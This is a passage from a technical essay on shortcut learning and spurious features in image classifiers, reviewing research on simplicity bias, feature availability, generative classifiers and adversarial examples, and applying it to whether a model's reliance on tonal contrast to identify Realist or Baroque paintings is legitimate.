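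A small change to the worked example has the same effect. Suppose there are 100 training paintings, five of them with the unusual tone, and each painting has a quirk found in no other, such as a particular crack. Each quirk is a separate feature, with a value of 2 for its painting and 0 for the rest. The maximum-margin weights are now about 0.91 for the core feature and 0.71 for tone, and the classifier gets the five exceptions right by using their quirks.

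New paintings have different cracks, so the core feature contributes 0.18 to their scores and tone contributes 0.71. Accuracy is 100% on the training paintings, 95% on similar new ones and 5% on new ones where the correlation is reversed. The training method favours small weights, and memorising the five exceptions takes smaller weights than relying on the core feature alone. Real images contain many details that could play the same role as the cracks.

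### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can represent much more complicated rules than logistic regression can, so they could in principle combine all the useful features. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that these networks often use only the simplest one.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. If all high values belong to one category and all low values to the other, one piece is enough. If the categories alternate along the scale, the boundary needs several pieces, even if the feature predicts the label perfectly.

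Their theorem concerns data with one simple feature and one complex feature, both perfectly predictive, and many random inputs. It assumes a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed output weights and small random starting weights, trained on a suitable number of examples. Training uses the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once it is classified correctly by a large enough margin. After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and its weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one, where d is the number of inputs.

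The theorem does not cover cases where the simple feature is less reliable than the complex ones, but the experiments do. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many complex features that could each give 100%. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data, and randomly shuffling the simple feature between examples reduced this to 50%, the same as guessing. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%.

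They also stacked pairs of pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pairs used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone. Averaging several networks or training on deliberately altered examples did not solve the problem.

These datasets make the difference in simplicity unusually clear. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on such partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give one for networks with one hidden layer.

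How simple a feature of a painting is depends on how the model receives the image. Average brightness is a weighted sum of the pixels, so even logistic regression can compute it. A weighted sum cannot measure contrast. The stark patch from the opening section (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) and its negative (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) have the same contrast, and their average is a uniform grey. Any weighted sum gives the grey patch a score halfway between theirs, so it cannot score both stark patches above the grey one. A network with a hidden layer can easily score both higher. Measuring contrast is therefore less simple than measuring brightness, but probably much simpler than recognising a farm worker.

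### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. In the worked example, predictivity is 100% for the core feature and 95% for tone, but tone is more available because its values are five times as large. A feature is also less available when the model must undo a complicated transformation to recover it.

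Some reliance on a less predictive feature is sensible if it adds information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with a statistically optimal classifier:

Shortcut bias = model's reliance on the shortcut − optimal reliance on the shortcut

In experiments on artificial data, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%. When the other feature was equally predictive but more available, networks relied on it more. When it was 64 times as large, they relied on it too much even when its predictivity was 85%. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

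The researchers then encoded the features as the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. By the same reasoning, contrast across a whole canvas should be more available than a small object in one corner, though the experiment did not test contrast.

Their theorems compare networks with and without nonlinear units. They assume a two-layer network so wide that its training resembles kernel regression, a method that predicts from fixed similarities between examples. They also assume that each category forms a tight cluster, and they replace the exact similarity formula for ReLU units with a quadratic approximation. Under these assumptions, a linear network has no bias towards available features. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

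scale × μ

where μ increases with predictivity. It is 1.64 for a predictivity of 95% and 2.33 for 99%. A tonal feature with a scale of 1 and a predictivity of 95% scores 1.64, while a core feature with a scale of 0.2 and a predictivity of 99% scores only 0.47. The core feature would need a scale of about 0.71 to draw level.

The theorem for linear networks describes what the network eventually learns. It therefore doesn't contradict the worked example, where a linear classifier relied on tone after one training step because of the scale of that feature.

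Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on these birds. This is good evidence that availability matters in more realistic images, although availability is difficult to measure there independently of the model's behaviour.

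### Learning a shortcut before a combination

A core feature may combine properties that are useless separately. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study the simplest case. Each input is +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these two inputs predicts the label by itself. A third input equals the label except in a proportion λ of cases, and all the others are noise.

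The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step, using the logistic loss. It requires small starting weights, a small step size, enough units and large batches. λ must also be much smaller than 1 / log d, where d is the number of inputs, so the share of exceptions must approach zero as d grows. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even with about as much data as a network would need to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

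At first, the network's weights on both the shortcut and the XOR combination can grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because it predicts the label without any other input. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify the typical examples confidently, those examples change the weights very little. The exceptions are then too rare for the network to learn the combination from them.

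If λ stays constant, exceptions continue to affect training. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks eventually learned the XOR rule when λ was large enough. Some units represented the rule, while others still represented the shortcut. A linear probe could therefore find the shortcut in a network that no longer depends on it for most answers.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full theorem for constant λ. They analyse an idealised single unit, in which the weight on the XOR combination initially grows at the rate

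2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ) / λ)

This is about 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. If the result carries over to real networks, collecting more soft-toned Realist paintings might therefore help them learn a core feature considerably faster.

### When networks abandon shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, try to predict when a network will switch from a shortcut to a more complex rule. Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut needs larger weights than the complex rule, weight decay should gradually move the network away from it. The predicted delay is proportional to

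(1 / (step size × weight decay)) × ln(V_shortcut / V_complex)

where V is the sum of the squared weights for each solution. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a sufficiently small step size, and two kinds of solution that both fit the training data perfectly. It also assumes that the shortcut solution has larger weights and that the network reaches it first. These last two assumptions include much of what the theory needs to explain. The paper also defines the shortcut as the solution with larger weights, but then argues that networks find it first because its weights are smaller.

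The cracks example shows that the assumption about size can fail. Relying only on the core feature needs a weight of 5, so V is 25. Using tone with a weight of 1 and memorising five exceptions with a weight of 1 each gives a V of only 6, so weight decay would favour the shortcut.

The experiments offer limited support. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to small photographs in ten categories and varied how reliably the colour indicated the category. Accuracy on pictures without borders was 78% when the colour indicated the right category half the time, 59% when it did so 95% of the time, and 10%, the level of guessing, when it always did. The exceptions clearly helped the networks learn other features, but many theories would predict that.

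The predicted relationship between weight decay and delay did not hold in these experiments. In the main weight-decay test, accuracy without borders was 58–69% with weak decay and 55–58% with intermediate decay, which should have encouraged a switch. A larger network with batch normalisation, which rescales its activations during training, did perform best with intermediate decay. No switch occurred on Waterbirds or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to an additional condition that the datasets did not meet. At present, the theory is a hypothesis about some networks and cannot predict when a model would stop using tonal contrast.

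### Generative classifiers

The explanations above mostly concern discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of a label given an image and have little left to learn once a shortcut gives the right answer. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image is for each label, then uses Bayes' rule:

P(label | image) ∝ P(image | label) × P(label)

To model a whole picture of a cow on grass, it must represent the cow as well as the grass.

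In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test image, had the model remove it once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they used a language model that predicts the words of a comment from its label.

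They compared these with ordinary classifiers and three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. The difficult cases came from the lowest-accuracy group, a new source, or both.

| Dataset | Difficult cases: ordinary | Difficult cases: best alternative | Difficult cases: generative | Usual test: ordinary | Usual test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
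| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifiers did best on the difficult cases in all five datasets, but their lead on CelebA was tiny, and on CivilComments they lost almost 11 points on the usual test. None of the methods had information about the spurious features. This put one of the alternatives at a disadvantage because it normally uses data balanced for those features.

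Li and colleagues also tested why the generative approach helped. On CivilComments, typical examples soon stopped changing an ordinary classifier but kept changing the generative one. Making ordinary image classifiers larger did not close the gap on Waterbirds.

Generative classifiers can still rely on a shortcut when the core feature is noisy. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, weights each feature by the difference between its category averages, divided by its variance within a category. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the core feature in the worked example, that feature contributes about 89 to the score on average, and tone contributes 9.5. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the core feature contributes only 5.6, so tone usually decides the category when the two disagree. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in their artificial data,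 where the generative method did worse than logistic regression once the core feature was noisy enough.

The researchers trained every model from scratch, so the comparison may not apply to models such as Qwen3 that have already learned from huge collections. They also say the diffusion classifiers need an impractical amount of computation, because each answer requires many passes through the network. A generative classifier also still uses tone. If nearly all Realist paintings in the collection have strong contrast, it will treat contrast as a consistent sign of Realism.

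### The choice of core feature

These theories explain why a network might learn contrast before a more complex property, but the researchers who design the data choose which property should determine the label. In the worked example, we could rename the tonal feature "core" and the other feature "spurious" without changing the weights. The exceptions would then be mislabelled paintings, and a classifier that learned to fit them would be getting worse.

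In some tasks, researchers can prove that a property is irrelevant. Tanaka and colleagues used a model to predict the performance of optimisation algorithms that use only the order of a set of values. Stretching the values without changing their order cannot affect how these algorithms perform, but it reduced the variation explained by the model from 85% to 23%. The lost accuracy must therefore have come from a shortcut.

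No comparable proof exists for softening the contrast in a painting. A historian might still call a Sargent painting Realist after this change, but say that a Caravaggio had lost part of what makes it tenebrist.

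## When an unexpected feature counts as spurious

If contrast matters more to a Caravaggio than to a Sargent, a classifier may be mistaken to rely on it for the Sargent but not for the Caravaggio. Machine-learning researchers would ask whether the contrast is spurious, but they use that word in at least four senses, each of which requires different evidence.

### Four senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. For example, tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the brightness would not affect the tides, but someone could still use the brightness to predict them fairly well.

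Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that few machine-learning papers use "spurious" in its statistical sense. They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, discarded the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and examined why the remaining 287 objected to such features. Only 12 (4%) gave a causal reason. The other reasons fell into four groups.

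| Sense | Objection to the feature | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It has nothing to do with the task | 104 (36%) |
| Generalisability | It does not predict the category in new data | 126 (44%) |
| Human-likeness | A person would not use it for the task | 53 (18%) |
| Harmfulness | Using it harms people | 80 (28%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers gave more than one reason, often because a bad feature tends to be bad in several ways. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays. Hospitals placed the token differently, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was. The token has nothing to do with lungs, and no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it. It could also mislead the classifier at a new hospital, which could harm patients.

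The percentages are approximate. Many papers only hinted at their reasons, and Bell and Wang settled the categories by discussion.

The senses can also conflict, as in software that flags abusive comments. People often direct online abuse at minority groups, so a word such as "gay" can help to predict that a comment is abusive. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable, so it is not spurious in the sense of generalisability, but it is spurious in the sense of harmfulness because the software also flags people who mention their own identity. A human moderator who read the whole comment would not treat the word alone as abuse. The word's relevance depends on the task. It could help to estimate how much abuse a forum contains, but it is a poor reason to remove a particular comment.

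Each sense leaves something for researchers to specify:

- Relevance depends on the exact task. One ImageNet photograph shows a person proudly holding a fish, under the label "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of categories includes "tench" but not "angler".
- Generalisability depends on which new data matter, since no useful feature predicts the category in every possible collection.
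- Human-likeness depends on which people researchers choose as the standard, because some findings about visual perception differ between cultures. It is also an odd standard for a medical system that is meant to outperform doctors.
- Harmfulness depends on which harms count.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects the developer's expectations rather than a property of the data. Those expectations do determine the standard a feature is judged by, but not whether the feature meets it. For example, a museum can decide which paintings its classifier must handle, but it cannot decide whether contrast predicts Realism among those paintings.

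### Features that people cannot see

Human-likeness is the easiest of these standards to challenge, because a feature may be useful even if people don't use it. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In one case, a network labelled a slightly altered image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

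Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers treated these errors as quirks of the networks or of the training sample, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes often alter features that do predict the category.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

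average of y × f(image) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. For some γ above zero,

average of the lowest possible y × f(image + change) ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

Suppose two features each equal y in 95% of images and −y in the other 5%. Both have a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If invisible changes can shift the first feature by at most 0.3, its usefulness never falls below 0.6, so it is robust. If invisible changes can give the second feature the wrong sign in every image, its usefulness falls to −1, so it is non-robust.

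To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new category for each photograph in an ordinary training set. They altered each photograph very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the new category, then gave it that label. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

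In one version, the new labels were random. In the other, every picture in a category received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned what the animals looked like would then call ordinary dogs cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
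| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most persuasive, although its figures are the lowest. With random labels, the alterations might have added a little visible information about the new category, and Gabriel Goh found in a reply that this could account for a small amount of accuracy. In the last row, the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the classifier must have learned something in the tiny alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

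Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

Tonal contrast is probably a robust feature, so these results are not directly about it. An adversary who can change each pixel of the stark patch (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) by at most 0.03 can only lower its RMS contrast from 0.4 to 0.37. But if even invisible features can be valid predictors, it is harder to dismiss a visible one just because experts do not use it.

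### Whether these features transfer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in networks trained with labels. A network can learn to associate even a meaningless planted pattern with a label, so they argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

The researchers compared training with labels to three methods that do not need labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers made one set of pictures intended to contain only robust features and another intended to contain only non-robust ones. After training networks on each set, they measured how well a linear probe could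 classify ordinary photographs from the networks' activations.

Each method's score was its accuracy divided by its accuracy when trained on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues, for training with labels only, were 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

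This is good evidence that non-robust features are less widely useful, but it does not overturn the relabelling experiment, because Li and colleagues used a different kind of altered picture, which Ilyas and colleagues had made for another test. The comparison with planted patterns is also weak, because a planted pattern only helps with photographs that contain it, and the classifiers in the relabelling experiment did well on unaltered photographs.

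Transfer across training methods is also a questionable test of whether a feature such as tone is spurious. Contrastive learning usually involves randomly changing the brightness and contrast of training images, which trains the network to ignore those properties. Tonal contrast could therefore transfer poorly even for a category that people had explicitly defined by its contrast.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily tiny alterations to the input misled the model. Training models to resist such alterations reduced superposition in both the small models and ResNet18.

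In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine this explanation with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a small model with 100 features, training against alterations removed exactly the 70 that Elimadi designed to be non-robust. But the design made those features 30 times weaker than the others, so the result is not very surprising. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could store a predictive feature in a way that makes it easy to disrupt. A classifier's vulnerability to tiny changes is therefore weak evidence that its features are spurious.

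### Artefacts that predict

None of these studies establishes what the invisible features are. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that, besides real properties of the objects or random noise, they could be artefacts, which are patterns that the method of observation or processing helps to create. Artefacts can be predictive. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to locate a light source, although much of its appearance comes from the lens.

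Buckner gives another example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees in a certain forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no visual migraines anywhere else during his stay, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

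He connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two predict different colours afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they are in the habit of classifying things that way. W. V. Quine added that evolution had favoured habits that worked.

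Buckner suggests that neural networks might start from habits that differ from people's and work as well or better. His main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold and that beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He supposes for the sake of argument that such programs succeed by using patterns spread across the whole protein that people cannot grasp. In his view, whether scientists should rely on these patterns depends on whether the patterns are artefacts and on what the scientists want to do with them. Even an artefact, such as a lens flare, can be useful to someone who knows how it arises.

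He proposes two tests. One is triangulation, or checking whether the same pattern appears with very different methods. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods works in a similar way. But networks trained on the same photographs could all pick up the same trace of a camera, so triangulation for paintings would need new photographs as well as new networks.

The other test is intervention. Preventing the aura with medication would not change the forest. But if scientists could produce a chosen fold by manipulating a pattern in a protein, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was not just an artefact. Buckner accepts that this test may be too strict for some sciences.

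Buckner himself raises the most serious objection, which is that whether something is an artefact can depend on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted audiences to see them. If "artefact" just means an unwanted pattern, calling contrast an artefact gives no reason not to want it.

The objection is convincing against that definition, but where a pattern comes from does not depend on anyone's purpose, just as a flare comes from the lens whether or not the director likes it. Researchers can therefore first find out whether a cue comes from the object or the equipment, as they have tried to do with retinal photographs, and then decide whether the cue suits their purpose.

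Buckner also warns against dismissing features just because people cannot perceive them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see patterns in feathers that look plain to us. Those patterns are real, and they may explain why a mating display works.

This argument is stronger for proteins and feathers than for artistic styles. An experiment can show how a protein folds, whatever biologists expected. No comparable measurement could show that a painting was Realist if all informed historians disagreed, because artists, critics and historians created the category "Realism". An unfamiliar feature could predict their judgements or show that those judgements were inconsistent, but it could not prove them wrong in the same way. Attribution is more like protein folding, because whether Sargent painted a canvas does not depend on what historians think.

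### Use, reliability and meaning

An experiment showing that Qwen3 relies on tonal contrast would not be enough to show that the model understands style formally, much as Wölfflin did. That conclusion combines three claims about contrast, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model uses contrast | Changing only the contrast changes the model's answer |
| Contrast is reliable | Contrast predicts the style in new paintings and new photographs |
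| Contrast belongs to the meaning of the style | Historians treat it as part of what makes a painting an example of the style |

None of these claims implies the others. The pneumonia classifier used the metal token, although the token was unreliable at other hospitals. A pigment invented in the 19th century is reliable evidence that a canvas does not date from the 17th, but it is not part of what "Baroque" means. Chiaroscuro is closely tied to the idea of Baroque painting, but it may be a fairly unreliable sign by itself, because some bright Baroque ceilings lack it and many later paintings have it.

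Reliability also depends on the other styles on the list. In an invented example, a collection has equal numbers of Baroque, Realist and Rococo paintings, and strong contrast appears in 80% of the Baroque paintings, 60% of the Realist and 30% of the Rococo.

| Styles on the list | Share of all paintings that are Realist | Share of high-contrast paintings that are Realist |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and Rococo | 50% | 67% |
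| Realism and Baroque | 50% | 43% |
| All three | 33% | 35% |

Strong contrast is evidence for Realism in the first row, evidence against it in the second and almost useless in the third, although the paintings are the same. Limpijankit and colleagues found that models did well on a control set of five very distinct styles, and they suggest that the main sets were harder because their styles were closely related. A cue that separates very distinct styles may therefore not work on closely related ones.

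Even if all three claims were true, the model might not understand style. A short program could label every image with an RMS contrast above 0.3 "Baroque". It would use a formal property that belongs to the usual idea of the style, and it might be fairly reliable in a suitable collection, but it would also label an image of a chessboard "Baroque".

Better evidence of formal understanding would show that the model distinguishes between ways of arranging light and dark. It should tell a spotlit figure from a chessboard with the same RMS contrast, and recognise a similar handling of light in an engraving. It should also take account of outlines and depth, as Wölfflin did. Qwen3's use of the Doré concept for paintings in different styles is weak evidence of this, because a simple sum with fixed weights could produce the same result.

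### Contrast as a sign of Realism and of Baroque

The four senses of "spurious" give different verdicts for the two styles.

| Sense | Contrast as a sign of Realism | Contrast as a sign of Baroque | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Probably spurious, if the task is to apply historians' idea of Realism | Not spurious | A definition of the task and the style, written before anyone sees the model's results |
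| Generalisability | Unknown | Unknown | Tests on new painters, collections and photographs |
| Human-likeness | Apparently spurious, since historians did not at first connect it with the style | Not spurious | Tests of what changes historians' own answers |
| Harmfulness | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | A list of who could lose from errors, and error rates for those groups |

The verdicts differ on relevance and human-likeness because Realism is mainly about ordinary contemporary subjects, whereas chiaroscuro is an established part of the idea of Baroque painting. The verdict on relevance could change with the task. If a developer only wants to reproduce WikiArt's labels, anything that predicts them is relevant, including the labelers' habits.

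The formal definition of a spurious feature from the previous section is the right test for generalisability, because it compares what the feature adds in training with what it adds in use. The style's definition isn't enough. In some museums, contrast could predict Realism better than it predicts Baroque, even though it is less central to the meaning of Realism.

Neither use of contrast is harmful in a research study, but either could be in a search tool that museums and dealers relied on. If the tool missed Realist paintings with soft tones, painters who worked that way could become harder to find. Soft-toned Baroque paintings could also become harder to find, even though contrast is a legitimate sign of the style.

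The Baroque verdicts also depend on the contrast coming from the painting itself. If it came from a museum's lighting, historians would still accept tonal contrast as a sign of the style, but they would reject the lighting as a source of it.

### Criteria that experts overlook or supply afterwards

Whether a feature counts as relevant or human-like depends on what historians say about their own judgements, and those reports may be incomplete. A historian might respond to contrast when recognising a Realist painting but cite only the painting's subject as the reason. Contrast would then be a criterion that the historian used without noticing, and a model that relied on it would not be using a spurious feature in the sense of human-likeness.

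People can sometimes use more information than they realise. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone that used images that looked like nonsense but had been confidently labelled by networks. Participants guessed which label a computer had chosen, and did well above chance for most of the images. They had some sense of what the networks were responding to, even though they would not normally have given the images those labels.

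Researchers could also test historians with the contrast edit proposed for Qwen3. They could show one group original paintings from several styles and another group lower-contrast copies, and ask both to name the styles. If historians labelled the lower-contrast Realist paintings "Realism" less often than the originals, contrast would be influencing their judgments, whether or not they mentioned it. The paintings would have to be unfamiliar, since a historian who recognised a Sargent could name its style without relying on contrast.

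The opposite error is to supply a reason after the fact. The main Columbia test partly guards against this, because the historians named a style before they saw any concepts. But the more detailed discussions that followed focused on concepts whose relevance was not obvious, so the historians were looking for explanations where they would be most inclined to accept a plausible but wrong one.

The historians may have come to accept the Doré concept for Rossetti's *The Garland* because they understood the model better, or because the other concepts they saw with it made almost anything look Romantic. Researchers could test this by showing a new group of historians the same set of concepts, with a random one in place of the Doré concept. If the new group found the random concept equally sensible, we would learn little about the model from the explanation.

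The contrast explanation for the Sargent needs testing on other paintings. The two historians who suggested it could write down what they mean, such as a pale figure against a dark background with light from one side. Other historians, who know nothing about the model, could mark which of a new set of paintings fit that description, and a third group could name each painting's style. If the description predicted the label "Realism" better than the subject alone did, the two historians would have found a regularity that their colleagues had overlooked. They could then use it as evidence about a painting, as they use pigment, without making it part of the definition of Realism.
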